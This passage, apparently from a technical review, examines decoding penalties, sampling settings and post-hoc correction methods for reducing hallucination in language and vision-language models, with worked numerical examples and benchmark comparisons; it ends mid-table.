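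*OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a penalty for models that describe images. It is based on a pattern in attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Some tokens get a large weight from one later token after another. Many of these are full stops or quotation marks, which carry little information of their own. Huang and colleagues suppose that the model uses such a token as a summary of the text so far. Later tokens then depend too much on the summary and too little on the image, which comes at the start of the input. Once the text mentions a road, for example, the model may add cars because it learned to associate the two in training.

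To measure the pattern, the program looks only at recently generated text. For each token there, it takes the weights given by the tokens that follow, multiplies each weight by 50, and multiplies the results together. Suppose three tokens in a row each give a full stop a weight of 0.04 and the word "bowl" a weight of 0.01. The full stop scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and "bowl" scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The highest score becomes the penalty:

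adjusted logit = logit − α · highest column score

The default α is 1. OPERA uses beam search, keeping five partial texts and considering five possible next tokens for each. A partial text with a strong column accumulates penalties and drops in the ranking.

The column becomes visible only after several more tokens, and by then all five partial texts may contain the hallucination. OPERA therefore also has a rollback rule. The program records the position of the strongest column at each recent step. If the same position comes up at least 15 times, it deletes everything after that token and continues with a different next token. It can return to the same place up to five times before it goes back one token further.

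Huang and colleagues call the method a "nearly free lunch" because it needs no training, extra data or outside knowledge. It does need more computation, because the program must obtain attention weights for up to 25 candidate continuations at each step, and every rollback discards text already generated. The researchers warn that using many candidates takes a lot of time, but they publish no running times.

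### What OPERA adds to beam search

The tests used four open models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. For CHAIR, the models described 500 photographs. The table shows greedy decoding, ordinary beam search and OPERA, in that order. Lower CHAIR-S scores and higher POPE scores are better.

| Model | CHAIR-S, up to 512 tokens | CHAIR-S, up to 64 tokens | POPE, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
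| InstructBLIP | 58.8 → 55.6 → 46.4% | 30.0 → 21.4 → 16.6% | 80.0 → 84.4 → 84.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 → 30.6 → 26.2% | 24.2 → 23.6 → 22.6% | 58.5 → 70.3 → 73.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 → 48.8 → 44.6% | 20.6 → 18.8 → 14.2% | 82.2 → 84.9 → 85.4% |
| Shikra | 55.8 → 50.4 → 36.2% | 22.0 → 20.2 → 14.2% | 81.1 → 82.5 → 82.7% |

Beam search is the fair comparison because OPERA is built on it. On POPE, most of the improvement over greedy decoding came from beam search, and OPERA added only 0.2 to 3 points. Huang and colleagues expected a small gain on POPE because answers of fewer than ten tokens are too short for a column to form.

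The CHAIR results are stronger. OPERA beat beam search on CHAIR-S with every model at both length limits, and Shikra's score for long captions fell by 14 points. The exception is LLaVA-1.5 with long captions, where beam search did worse than greedy decoding and OPERA's gain mostly made up for that loss. OPERA's final result differed from greedy decoding by two captions out of 500. For MiniGPT-4, OPERA did not improve on beam search at either limit in the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated (CHAIR-I).

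Huang and colleagues observed that OPERA shortened the captions slightly but did not report object recall. GPT-4V rated LLaVA-1.5's captions as more accurate with OPERA (6.32 against 5.53 out of 10) and equally detailed. Their examples suggest that the type of detail changed. With beam search, LLaVA-1.5 described a bowl of bananas, nuts and oatmeal, then added a bottle, a cup and a book. With OPERA, it instead described how the bananas were arranged and how appetising the dish looked, which CHAIR does not check. With beam search, MiniGPT-4 got stuck repeating a sentence about an oven, but with OPERA it stopped after one sentence.

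When Huang and colleagues tested the rollback and the penalty separately, each lowered CHAIR-S for all four models. With Shikra, the rollback alone reduced it from 50.4% to 46.8%, the penalty alone to 41.8%, and both together to 36.2%. The strength of the penalty made little difference. Raising α from 0.1 to 10 lowered InstructBLIP's CHAIR-S only from 47.6% to 45.4%, and the other models showed no steady trend. Huang and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it may also result from multiplying the weights together. Fifteen weights that each equal 2 after scaling give a score of 32,768, and even with an α of 0.1 the penalty is far larger than any logit.

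The evidence that the columns lead to hallucination is weaker than the evidence that OPERA lowers CHAIR scores. Huang and colleagues counted hallucinations in 100 images and found that many began within ten tokens after a column. Using 5,000 images, they also split captions at the summary tokens and found more hallucinated objects in the later pieces. Both findings have simpler explanations. If a caption has a full stop every 18 tokens and most full stops form columns, more than half of all words fall within ten tokens after one. Mentions also become less reliable later in a caption anyway. To link columns to errors, Huang and colleagues would have to compare passages with and without a column at the same point in the caption.

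Even a well-established link between the columns and hallucination would not show that the columns cause it. The model might form a column whenever it finishes describing what is clearly visible, and then guess because little is left to describe. In that case, a penalty could still help by steering the text away from new topics, but it wouldn't make the model use the image more. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the attention itself and measuring the effect on errors.

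### Penalising uncertainty

Other developers treat a model's uncertainty about the next token as the warning sign of hallucination. They usually measure it by entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, trained five copies of each captioning model to separate two sources of entropy.

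Suppose three copies have to choose among three words. If every copy gives each word a third, they agree that the choice is open. If each copy is 98% sure of a different word, they disagree. The average prediction is the same in both cases, with an entropy of about 1.1. Xiao and Wang call the part that the copies share aleatoric uncertainty and the part due to disagreement epistemic. In the second case, about 0.99 of the 1.1 is epistemic. They subtract one or both from the beam-search score:

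score = log probability − λ · uncertainty

Xiao and Wang had good reason to treat uncertainty as a sign of hallucination. Among sentences generated from Wikipedia tables, human judges found 99% of the least uncertain faithful to the table, but only 41% of the most uncertain. The link was weaker for individual words. In four captioning models, the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and hallucinated objects was between 0.27 and 0.36, so uncertainty accounted for at most 13% of the variation. Xiao and Wang acknowledge that a very confident model can still hallucinate. Their penalty doesn't help in such cases because it acts only on uncertainty.

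With the strongest epistemic penalty, the share of hallucinated objects in one model's captions fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, and the number of objects mentioned fell from 7,328 to 6,493. The captions therefore contained roughly 170 fewer hallucinated objects and 670 fewer correct ones. Removing the same number of mentions at random would have eliminated only about 46 hallucinations, so the penalty does pick out doubtful objects, but it removes about four correct mentions for every hallucinated one. Penalising aleatoric uncertainty worked worse. At the highest setting, 28% of the captions were generic phrases such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

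For the table sentences, people judged 100 outputs at each setting. Faithfulness rose from 79% to 84% with a moderate penalty and fell back to 80% with a stronger one, while fluency dropped from 92% to 83% and then 73%. With samples this small, the five-point gain could be due to chance. In one case, the moderate penalty removed a garbled claim about the film for which Janet Gaynor won an Oscar. In another, the stronger penalty removed the correct fact that an athlete had earned his score at the 2008 Summer Olympics.

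The uncertain words often came up when the image was hard to make out, such as a blurred photograph or candles that looked like cakes. Such images can cause both the uncertainty and the error. A penalty can make the model avoid the word "cake", but does not help it recognise the candles. Training and running five models also takes a lot of computation, and *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2023) points out that the method does not work with top-k sampling.

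### Switching scores when the model is unsure

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, use entropy as a switch. While the model is fairly sure of the next token, beam search proceeds normally. When entropy reaches a threshold τ, the score changes to

log p(token, given the article and the text so far) − λ · log p(token, given only the text so far)

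Like context-aware decoding, this method contrasts predictions with and without the article, but a separate language model supplies the prediction without it. With λ at 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between article and token, or how much the article raises the token's probability. The switch is meant to counter the model's tendency to use common phrases when it is uncertain how to continue. It also limits the damage to other tokens. Using the contrast at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with human summaries, by 3.1%, compared with 1.0% with the switch.

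Their evidence comes from 500 BBC summaries in which people had marked the unsupported passages. In one of two summarisation models, entropy averaged 2.39 at faithful tokens and 3.11 at the first token of a hallucination. In the other, the averages were 3.69 and 4.20. At later tokens of a hallucination, entropy was almost back to the faithful level, at 2.45 in the first model and 3.74 in the second. Entropy therefore gives some warning that a hallucination is about to begin but hardly distinguishes the rest of it from faithful text.

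The effect on finished summaries was small and inconsistent. A measure that van der Poel and colleagues call FACTScore (not the FActScore used for biographies) rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for a model trained only on BBC articles, and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART, a stronger pretrained model. FactCC, another automatic measure of agreement with the article, fell from 0.221 to 0.193 for the BBC-only model and from 0.232 to 0.227 for BART. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its classifier was trained on the same kind of summaries. No human judges rated the new summaries.

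They also show that the switch lowers the scores of tokens marked as hallucinated, but they had chosen λ and τ partly to achieve this on the same 500 summaries. Even so, BART's hallucinated tokens lost no more on average than its faithful ones. Only the first token of a hallucination lost more, 0.13 against 0.07 on a logarithmic scale. In one of their own examples, the article is about a driver who killed a motorcyclist, but the weaker model with the switch wrote that he had crashed into a car and killed a couple.

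### Re-ranking answers with Differential Penalty Decoding

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attributive Reasoning for Hallucination Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, penalise whole answers. Their method, Differential Penalty Decoding, generates five different answers by varying the temperature. It then measures the model's internal activity for each one, including the outputs of its layers, its attention and the words in the question that influenced the answer most. The further these measurements are from the values typical of correct answers, the larger the penalty *P*:

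new score = old score · e^(−α*P*)

When asked for the longest river in Northern Ireland, the model gave the River Lagan a score of 0.69 and the correct answer, the River Bann, 0.62. Penalties of 0.75 for the Lagan and 0.17 for the Bann lowered their scores to 0.32 and 0.52, making the Bann the top answer. The penalties could correct the answer only because the Bann was already among the five candidates.

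The abstract reports an improvement of up to 28.25%. The closest figure in the results is a relative increase of 28.23% for LLaMA-13B on MC1, the multiple-choice measure of TruthfulQA that counts how often the best-scoring option is true. The score rose from 28.6% to 36.6%, a gain of eight percentage points over the unaltered model. A bigger Mistral model gained 45% on another measure. Compared with the best rival decoding method for each of four 7B models, the gain on MC1 was between 1.8 and 4.5 points. In *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) start from the same 37.6% baseline for Llama 2 7B and reach 50.7% with a contrastive method, slightly above the 49.6% that Chen and colleagues report.

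The comparison with DoLa is also uneven, because Differential Penalty Decoding uses known correct answers and DoLa does not. Chen and colleagues derive the penalties from these answers separately for each dataset, then test on other questions from the same dataset. This makes the method closer to a trained error detector, and the results do not show how it would perform on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

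Chen and colleagues support their signs with charts showing that the layer outputs of Llama 2 7B differ between correct and incorrect answers. But the attention outputs were highly similar for both, and removing the penalty based on that similarity made almost no difference. The penalty on influential words was the most useful. In the river example, those words were "longest river" and "Northern Ireland", which any correct answer would also depend on. The penalty may help identify wrong answers, but that doesn't mean attention to those words caused them.

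### Unlucky draws and wrong first choices

A lower temperature or a smaller p in top-p truncation can prevent an error only when the model ranks the right token first but the sampler would have drawn another. Neither can correct a wrong top-ranked token, because temperature divides all logits by the same positive number, which preserves their order, and truncation removes tokens from the bottom of the list.

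Suppose a model answers 100 questions with one token each. On 70 questions it gives the right answer a probability of 80%, and on the other 30 it gives the right answer 20% and a single wrong answer 80%. Sampling produces 38 errors on average, 14 in the first group and 24 in the second. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer, so it removes the 14 errors in the first group but gets all 30 questions in the second group wrong, including the six that sampling would get right on average. The total falls from 38 to 30, and no temperature setting can lower it further.

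*OPERA* compared top-p sampling at 0.9 with greedy decoding for image captions. With a 64-token limit, the average CHAIR-I across the four models was 10.0% with sampling and 9.0% with greedy decoding. With a 512-token limit, the averages were 16.3% and 15.9%. Removing randomness entirely therefore lowered the hallucination rate by at most a tenth, although top-p sampling had already excluded the least likely tokens.

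The baseline decoding method also matters. On POPE, greedy decoding and top-p sampling differed by less than one point for each of these models. In the SID experiments described earlier, however, LLaVA-1.5 gained four points on the random questions just by switching from sampling to greedy decoding.

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) proposes a compromise called factual-nucleus sampling. It assumes that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence, when many true continuations are possible, and more harm later, when only a few words would keep the sentence true. The method therefore lowers p with each token:

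p_t = max(ω, p · λ^(t−1))

Here *t* is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the rate of decay, and ω is a floor on p that preserves some variety. p returns to its original value at the start of each new sentence. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) set the original p and λ to 0.9 and ω to 0.7 for its comparison. With these settings, p falls from 0.90 to 0.81 to 0.73, then reaches its floor of 0.70 at the fourth token.

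In the sentence "The mayor is …", the name is the fourth token. Ordinary top-p at 0.9 keeps "Brandt", "Doyle" and "unknown". At 0.7 the program drops "unknown", which raises the probability of the outdated "Brandt" from 67% to 73%. The inventors report that open-ended text becomes more factual but less varied.

### Repetition and length penalties

A repetition penalty is meant to stop loops. In a common version, the program divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by a number such as 1.2 (or multiplies it, if the logit is negative). Unlike temperature, this can change which token ranks first, so it can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

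Suppose a model has written that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and continues with "The 1911 prize in Chemistry went to". The correct next name is "Curie" again, which has a logit of 6.0, while "Rutherford" (the 1908 Chemistry winner) has 5.2. Between the two, "Curie" has a probability of 69%. The penalty lowers its logit to 5.0 and its probability to 45%, so greedy decoding writes "Rutherford". If both logits had been ten points higher, the original probabilities would have been the same, but the penalty would have cut "Curie" to 13%. The damage depends on the absolute size of the logits, which is unrelated to the facts. Names, dates and technical terms are especially vulnerable because an accurate text often has to repeat them exactly. DoLa includes such a penalty, so any errors of this kind also affect its results.

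Length penalties affect how much the model writes. One such penalty, used in beam search, divides the total log probability by a power of the length. Suppose a 10-token caption has a total log probability of −8, and a version with an extra sentence has 20 tokens and a total of −13. With a power of 0.6, the scores are −2.01 and −2.15, so beam search picks the short caption. With a power of 1, they are −0.80 and −0.65, so it picks the long one. Both powers are within the usual range. If the extra sentence mentions a bench that isn't in the image, the lower power improves CHAIR-S, but it would also remove the sentence if the bench were real.

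## Before-and-after tests of correcting a finished answer

Penalties and sampling settings act while the model is writing. Post-hoc correction starts from a complete draft, so a second stage can look up whole claims and rewrite them. In his review, Huang sorts these methods by what new information is available in the second pass. Sometimes the same model rereads its own draft without any new information. Other systems add web pages, an object detector, or another model trained to repair captions. All of these methods can also introduce errors into correct statements.

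### Answers fixed and answers broken

Suppose a system answers a share *e* of all questions wrongly. A correction step fixes a share *a* of the wrong answers and breaks a share *b* of the right ones. Then

new error rate = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b

Suppose 20% of answers start out wrong (*e*), and correction fixes 30% of the wrong answers (*a*) but makes 5% of the right ones wrong (*b*). Of every 100 answers, 14 stay wrong and four of the 80 right ones become wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 18%. If *b* rises to 7.5%, correction makes as many answers wrong as it fixes, and the error rate stays at 20%.

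The break-even point is b = a · e/(1 − e), which depends heavily on how accurate the system was before correction. The table keeps *a* at 30%.

| Error rate before correction | Share of right answers broken at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.3% |

A correction step that helps a weak model can make a strong one worse. Huang recommends counting the wrong answers the step fixes separately from the right answers it makes wrong. Most published tests give only the net change, although readers can sometimes work out limits for the two numbers.

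### A second look with no new evidence

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) have one model write a draft, comment on it, and rewrite it using the comment. They repeat the last two steps up to four times, keeping all earlier drafts and comments in the prompt. They prompt the model to comment on a particular passage and propose a particular change, such as replacing a slow loop in a program with a formula.

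Having GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 correct their own answers improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. But none of the tasks measures hallucination. They include making a chat reply more engaging, reversing the sentiment of a review and speeding up code. The closest to a factual test is school mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, and the gain there was between 0 and 0.2 points. The models rarely noticed their errors. ChatGPT solved about 75% of the problems at the first attempt but commented that everything looked good on 94% of all its answers. The models could repair some errors once told about them, and the gain exceeded 5% when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

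Chain-of-Verification also relies on a single model, but has it answer different questions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide the work into four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the replies into account.

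ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the final list did not include her.

If the model can see its draft during the third step, it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore also tried a "factored" version, which puts each question into a separate prompt without the draft, and a version that then explicitly compares each reply with the draft. They tested these on biographies written by Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The share of supported claims (FActScore) was 55.9% for the plain drafts, 60.8% after correction with the draft in view, 63.7% with separate prompts and 71.4% with the added comparison.

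A model can sometimes correct itself without learning anything new because it has stored a fact that it fails to use in a long answer. When Llama 65B listed people by profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. On a harder set of lists, precision was 22% with open checking questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggested.

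### Corrections and deletions

For the lists of people, the best version of Chain-of-Verification raised precision from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, leaving about one name per list. If the method only removed names, then removing the same number at random would have eliminated an average of 2.07 wrong ones per list, so the checking questions would account for only 0.2 of the 2.27 wrong names removed.

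The results were better on biographies. The number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying by the FActScore, the share of facts that are supported, gives a rough count of supported facts, which fell only from 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported ones fell from 7.3 to 3.5. Deleting the same number of facts at random would have removed about 2.4 supported ones, so the method clearly found many of the right sentences to change or drop.

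A third test shows that Chain-of-Verification can also add correct information. The questions had several parts, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. Precision rose from 40% to 50%. Recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, rose from 38% to 46%, which deletion alone could not achieve. Part of the improvement may come from the prompts, because the Chain-of-Verification prompts contained worked examples of checked and revised answers and the baseline prompts did not.

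Some methods deliberately delete claims from an answer. Conformal factuality, as Huang describes it, splits a draft into claims, scores the uncertainty of each and removes the least reliable. Its developers set the threshold for removal using examples for which they know the right judgments, so that the remaining text meets a chosen standard of correctness. The guarantee applies on average to questions that resemble those examples, and any single answer may still contain an error. Deleting claims, like declining to answer, can reduce the number of errors per question asked without correcting any false claims.

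### Self-correction without an answer key

Some of the first reports of successful self-correction depended on an answer key. The program checked each answer against the key and asked the model to try again only if the answer was wrong. Correction therefore could not break a right answer, so *b* is zero. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated such tests with and without the key. It used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The table shows the percentage of right answers at the first attempt and after up to two rounds of correction.

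| Model and test | First answer | Corrected with the key | Corrected without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | not tested | 90.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | not tested | 36.5 |

With the answer key, GPT-3.5 fixed about 35% of its wrong answers to the math problems. A model that fixed the same share without the key would still gain if it broke fewer than 11% of its right answers. Without the key, however, GPT-3.5 broke more answers than it fixed. The gain on the multiple-choice test means even less, because knowing the first choice is wrong already rules out one option.

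On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4 gave nine wrong answers before correction and 22 after. A strong model has few errors to fix, so correction could have gained at most nine right answers here. Instead, it changed between 13 and 22 of the 191 right answers to wrong ones, depending on how many of the original nine errors it fixed.

The wording of the request explains part of the damage. In CommonSenseQA the wrong options often sound relevant, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking a model to review its answer pushes it toward another option. For GPT-4-Turbo, the least harmful of three prompts asked it to verify its answer and explain. Its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. The better prompt removed most of the harm to this model, but none of the three improved its score.

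Correction also takes extra computation, which could instead be used for a simpler method such as majority voting over independently sampled answers. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's solutions. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Two rounds of debate, which took nine answers in total, raised accuracy to 83.0%. A vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%, and a vote among three reached 82.5%. Debate is not the same as one model revising its own work, but the comparison shows why a gain over a single answer is weak evidence that criticism helps. Voting requires answers that a program can match with one another, so it does not suit long, varied text such as biographies.

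The first prompt can also be unfairly weak. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write a text containing a long list of given concepts, and correction raised the published score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and Self-Refine's correction procedure lowered that to 75.1%.

These results became the standard objection to self-correction, but they remained disputed. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues the opposite, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot". Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on facts in *Look Before You Leap*, where they ran Self-Refine on three open models from 2024 as a baseline for their own method. Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA ask for short factual answers, and F1 measures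 how much the words of an answer overlap with the expected ones.

| Model | FActScore, biographies | NQ, F1 | TriviaQA, F1 | TruthfulQA, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.1 → 50.7 | 25.2 → 20.9 | 54.6 → 55.1 | 62.9 → 61.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 47.0 → 47.8 | 14.9 → 12.7 | 54.4 → 46.8 | 66.3 → 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 → 44.0 | 22.9 → 19.8 | 56.0 → 47.3 | 65.0 → 65.1% |

The early verdict mostly holds for short answers. All three models did worse on Natural Questions after revising, and two did much worse on TriviaQA. The biographies improved a little with every model, in line with the larger gains from Chain-of-Verification. A long draft contains many separate claims, and a model may correct some of them on a second pass. But some of the gain may come from including fewer facts. On TruthfulQA, revised answers were more often informative but about as truthful as before.

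Neither Huang and colleagues nor Ryu and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate work, and often to recheck it, before they answer. That training could plausibly lower the share of right answers that a model changes to wrong ones, so the results for GPT-3.5 and a model with 7 billion parameters do not settle whether reasoning models can correct themselves.

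### Editing against retrieved text

RARR gives the second pass something new to read. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built it around PaLM, a Google language model from the same year. One of the worked examples in their prompts is a draft which states that, during sleep, breathing switches from one nostril to the other about every 45 minutes. The procedure runs as follows:

1. PaLM writes search queries about each point in the draft, such as how often the nostrils switch.
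2. The program sends each query to Google Search, cuts five web pages into passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. PaLM states how the draft and the passage would each answer the query. Here the answers are 45 minutes and two hours.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and changes them. The program rejects very large edits.

The reader receives the revised text with up to five supporting passages.

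Gao and colleagues compared RARR with EFEC, an older editor trained to correct claims using Wikipedia. They gave both editors the same drafts and retrieved evidence, so any difference in results comes from the editing. Human judges decided what share of the sentences the evidence supported and whether the revision fully preserved the draft's intent. Each row in the table covers 150 drafts.

| Drafts | Sentences supported, EFEC | Sentences supported, RARR | Intent preserved, EFEC | Intent preserved, RARR |
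|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to Natural Questions | 35.4 → 48.3% | 35.4 → 43.4% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 → 51.7% | 24.5 → 31.5% | 6.0% | 92.6% |
| Replies in conversations | 13.2 → 48.7% | 13.2 → 28.3% | 39.7% | 95.6% |

EFEC raised the share of supported sentences in the Natural Questions drafts by 12.9 points, and RARR raised it by 8.0. EFEC scored higher on support in every comparison, but often by cutting a passage to one sentence or dropping the later sentences. One draft named the chairman of an Indian pay commission, said the commission was created in 2014, and dated its report to 2016. EFEC kept only the statement about 2014, which was fully supported. RARR changed 2016 to the correct year, 2015, and left the rest unchanged.

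RARR has the opposite weakness. When it cannot find evidence for a claim, it usually keeps the claim, so more than half the sentences in the Natural Questions answers remained unsupported after editing. But this caution also protects correct text. RARR left untouched 90% of the Natural Questions drafts that already had nearly complete support, so it could have broken at most one in ten of them. Step 3, which checks for disagreement before any edit, helps protect correct text. When Gao and colleagues removed that step, the drafts changed more, and an automatic measure of support fell from 54.9% to 50.6% on Natural Questions, although it rose slightly on the chains of reasoning.

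Gao and colleagues point out that support from a source does not make a claim true. In one draft, RARR correctly found that the American series *In the Heat of the Night* was linked to MeTV, a channel that shows repeats. It then replaced NBC, the original broadcaster, with MeTV, making a correct statement false. Alansari and Luqman describe retrieval-based checking as extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside knowledge it uses.

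The researchers also ran a test that comes closer to measuring truth. They gave the revised texts back to PaLM and had it extract the answer to the original question. RARR improved the accuracy of these answers by roughly 5% on Natural Questions. On the chains of reasoning, every editor they tried lowered accuracy, by up to 2.6%.

### Checking a caption against the image

A model that captions an image may misread it, so *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses other vision models to check the caption against the image. GPT-3.5 first picks out the objects the caption mentions and writes questions about them. An object detector counts the objects, and a separate question-answering model identifies attributes such as colour. Woodpecker turns these results into a list of statements. GPT-3.5 then rewrites the caption to agree with the list and marks where each object is in the image.

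The team used a small version of POPE, with 50 images and six questions about each. The published rates are enough to calculate the number of errors of each kind on the random version of the test.

| Model (2023) | Absent objects affirmed, of 150 | Present objects missed, of 150 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 38 → 10 | 98 → 34 | 54.7 → 85.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 106 → 8 | 8 → 33 | 62.0 → 86.3% |
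| Otter | 70 → 8 | 13 → 32 | 72.3 → 86.7% |
| LLaVA | 18 → 5 | 24 → 32 | 86.0 → 87.7% |

The *Woodpecker* abstract highlights a gain of almost 31 points for MiniGPT-4, whose original answers were little better than chance. LLaVA gained less than two points. Correction removed 13 answers in which LLaVA wrongly said an object was present but made it miss eight more objects, a net gain of five questions out of 300. On the adversarial questions, where LLaVA started lower, it gained about seven points.

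After correction, the four models make nearly the same number of errors, however different they were before, which suggests that the detector decides most of the answers. Yin and colleagues show this more clearly with a stand-in model that ignores the image and always says "yes". Correction brought its accuracy on MME, a broader benchmark, to 79.2%, using information about the pictures that came entirely from the second stage.

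The improvement also depended on what the added models were good at. On MME, where each category has a maximum score of 200, the four models gained between 47 and 78 points on colours but only between 2 and 20 on positions. Yin and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to their question-answering model's poor performance on positions. GPT-4V rated the corrected descriptions as more accurate for all four models and more detailed for three. However, the test used only ten description requests, and GPT-4V could have counted the added object locations as detail.

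LURE needs more preparation than the other methods because it uses a specially trained reviser. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) start with correct captions and have GPT-3.5 insert objects that often appear in such scenes. They also replace objects with a placeholder if the captioning model was unsure about them or if they appear near the end of the caption. They then train a vision-language model to restore the correct caption from the image and the altered caption.

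To correct a new caption, LURE replaces uncertain objects and those mentioned late with the same placeholder. The reviser then fills each placeholder with an object it detects in the image, or removes the mention. Zhou and colleagues report that LURE outperformed the best earlier method on six open models, as measured by CHAIR, GPT ratings and human judgments. The CHAIR scores alone do not show how many correct mentions the reviser removed along with the wrong ones. The reviser works from the same image but has been trained on typical mistakes. It can still fail where it interprets the image poorly.

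### Errors that later sentences build on

Correcting claims one at a time works best when the claims are independent. Suppose a draft wrongly names Brandt as the mayor and adds two accurate sentences about Brandt's earlier career. An editor that changes only the name to "Doyle" fixes one claim but makes the other two false, because they now refer to Doyle. Scoring each claim separately would reveal the new errors, but a test that scores only the mayor's name would count the edit as a success.

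Gao and colleagues found a real example in a chain of reasoning about whether Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five on his fingers. The draft stated that he has five fingers on each hand and concluded that one hand was enough. RARR found an article that says he has four and corrected the number, but left the conclusion unchanged. The text was now better supported, but it contradicted itself and the final answer was still wrong.

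Ryu and colleagues use such chains to argue for intervening while the model is writing. In their example, the model picks Finland when the correct country is Estonia, and everything after that builds on the mistake. Intervening at the first wrong word can prevent the later errors if the mistake is detected in time. Post-hoc correction starts from the complete claim, which makes a useful search possible, but it must then revise everything that depends on that claim. Huang describes a compromise in which a system looks up a doubtful step in its reasoning and continues from what it finds.

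### Independent evidence and a good checker

Correction works best when the checker makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the answer. A current list of mayors would settle the mayor question, but sampling the same model many times might not. Huang notes that a model can give a widely memorised misconception consistently and with high confidence.

Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, a checker is wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent. If the checker's verdict always replaces the model's answer, correction fixes 90% of the wrong answers and breaks 10% of the right ones. This halves the error rate, to 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.10. But if the model was wrong on only 5% of the questions, the same checker would double its error rate to 10%. *Woodpecker* fits this pattern, as it produced large gains for the weak models and a small one for LLaVA. A model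 that already answered 95% of those POPE questions correctly would probably do worse with the same detector.

A system can use an imperfect checker safely by editing only where the evidence is clear. It will usually fix fewer errors but also break far fewer right answers, which is worthwhile when most answers are already right. RARR tries to do this with its disagreement step, though the MeTV example shows that a passage can seem to contradict a correct claim.

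Even outside evidence is less independent if the draft's wording determines what the search finds. Gao and colleagues tested using each sentence of a draft as the search query. For a sentence stating that California produces the most peaches, the search returned an article that repeated the claim. RARR's usual method searched with a question about which state produces the most peaches and found a newer article naming South Carolina. The neutral question made it easier to find evidence against the draft, but the resulting edit was an improvement only if the newer article was right.

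## Experiments that replace the contrast with a placebo

Contrastive decoding's cut-off, its sharpening effect and any general push toward "yes" can each raise a benchmark score without using any information about hallucination. A placebo control reproduces one of these side effects without the contrast, much as a drug trial gives some patients an inert pill. If the placebo scores as well as the real method, the score is not evidence that the contrast finds errors.

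*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025; not the team that built Woodpecker) presented such controls for image models. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) added measurements inside the model and more tests on captions. Both teams studied VCD, which adds noise to the image; instruction contrastive decoding, which adds a misleading instruction; and SID, which hides the most informative parts of the image. Both conclude that these methods do not reduce hallucination. Their data support that conclusion well for VCD and less well for SID.

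### How subtracting a noisy view produces "yes"

Suppose a model has to say whether there is a chair in a photograph. The logits below are invented.

| Pass | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 1.0 | 1.6 | 35% |
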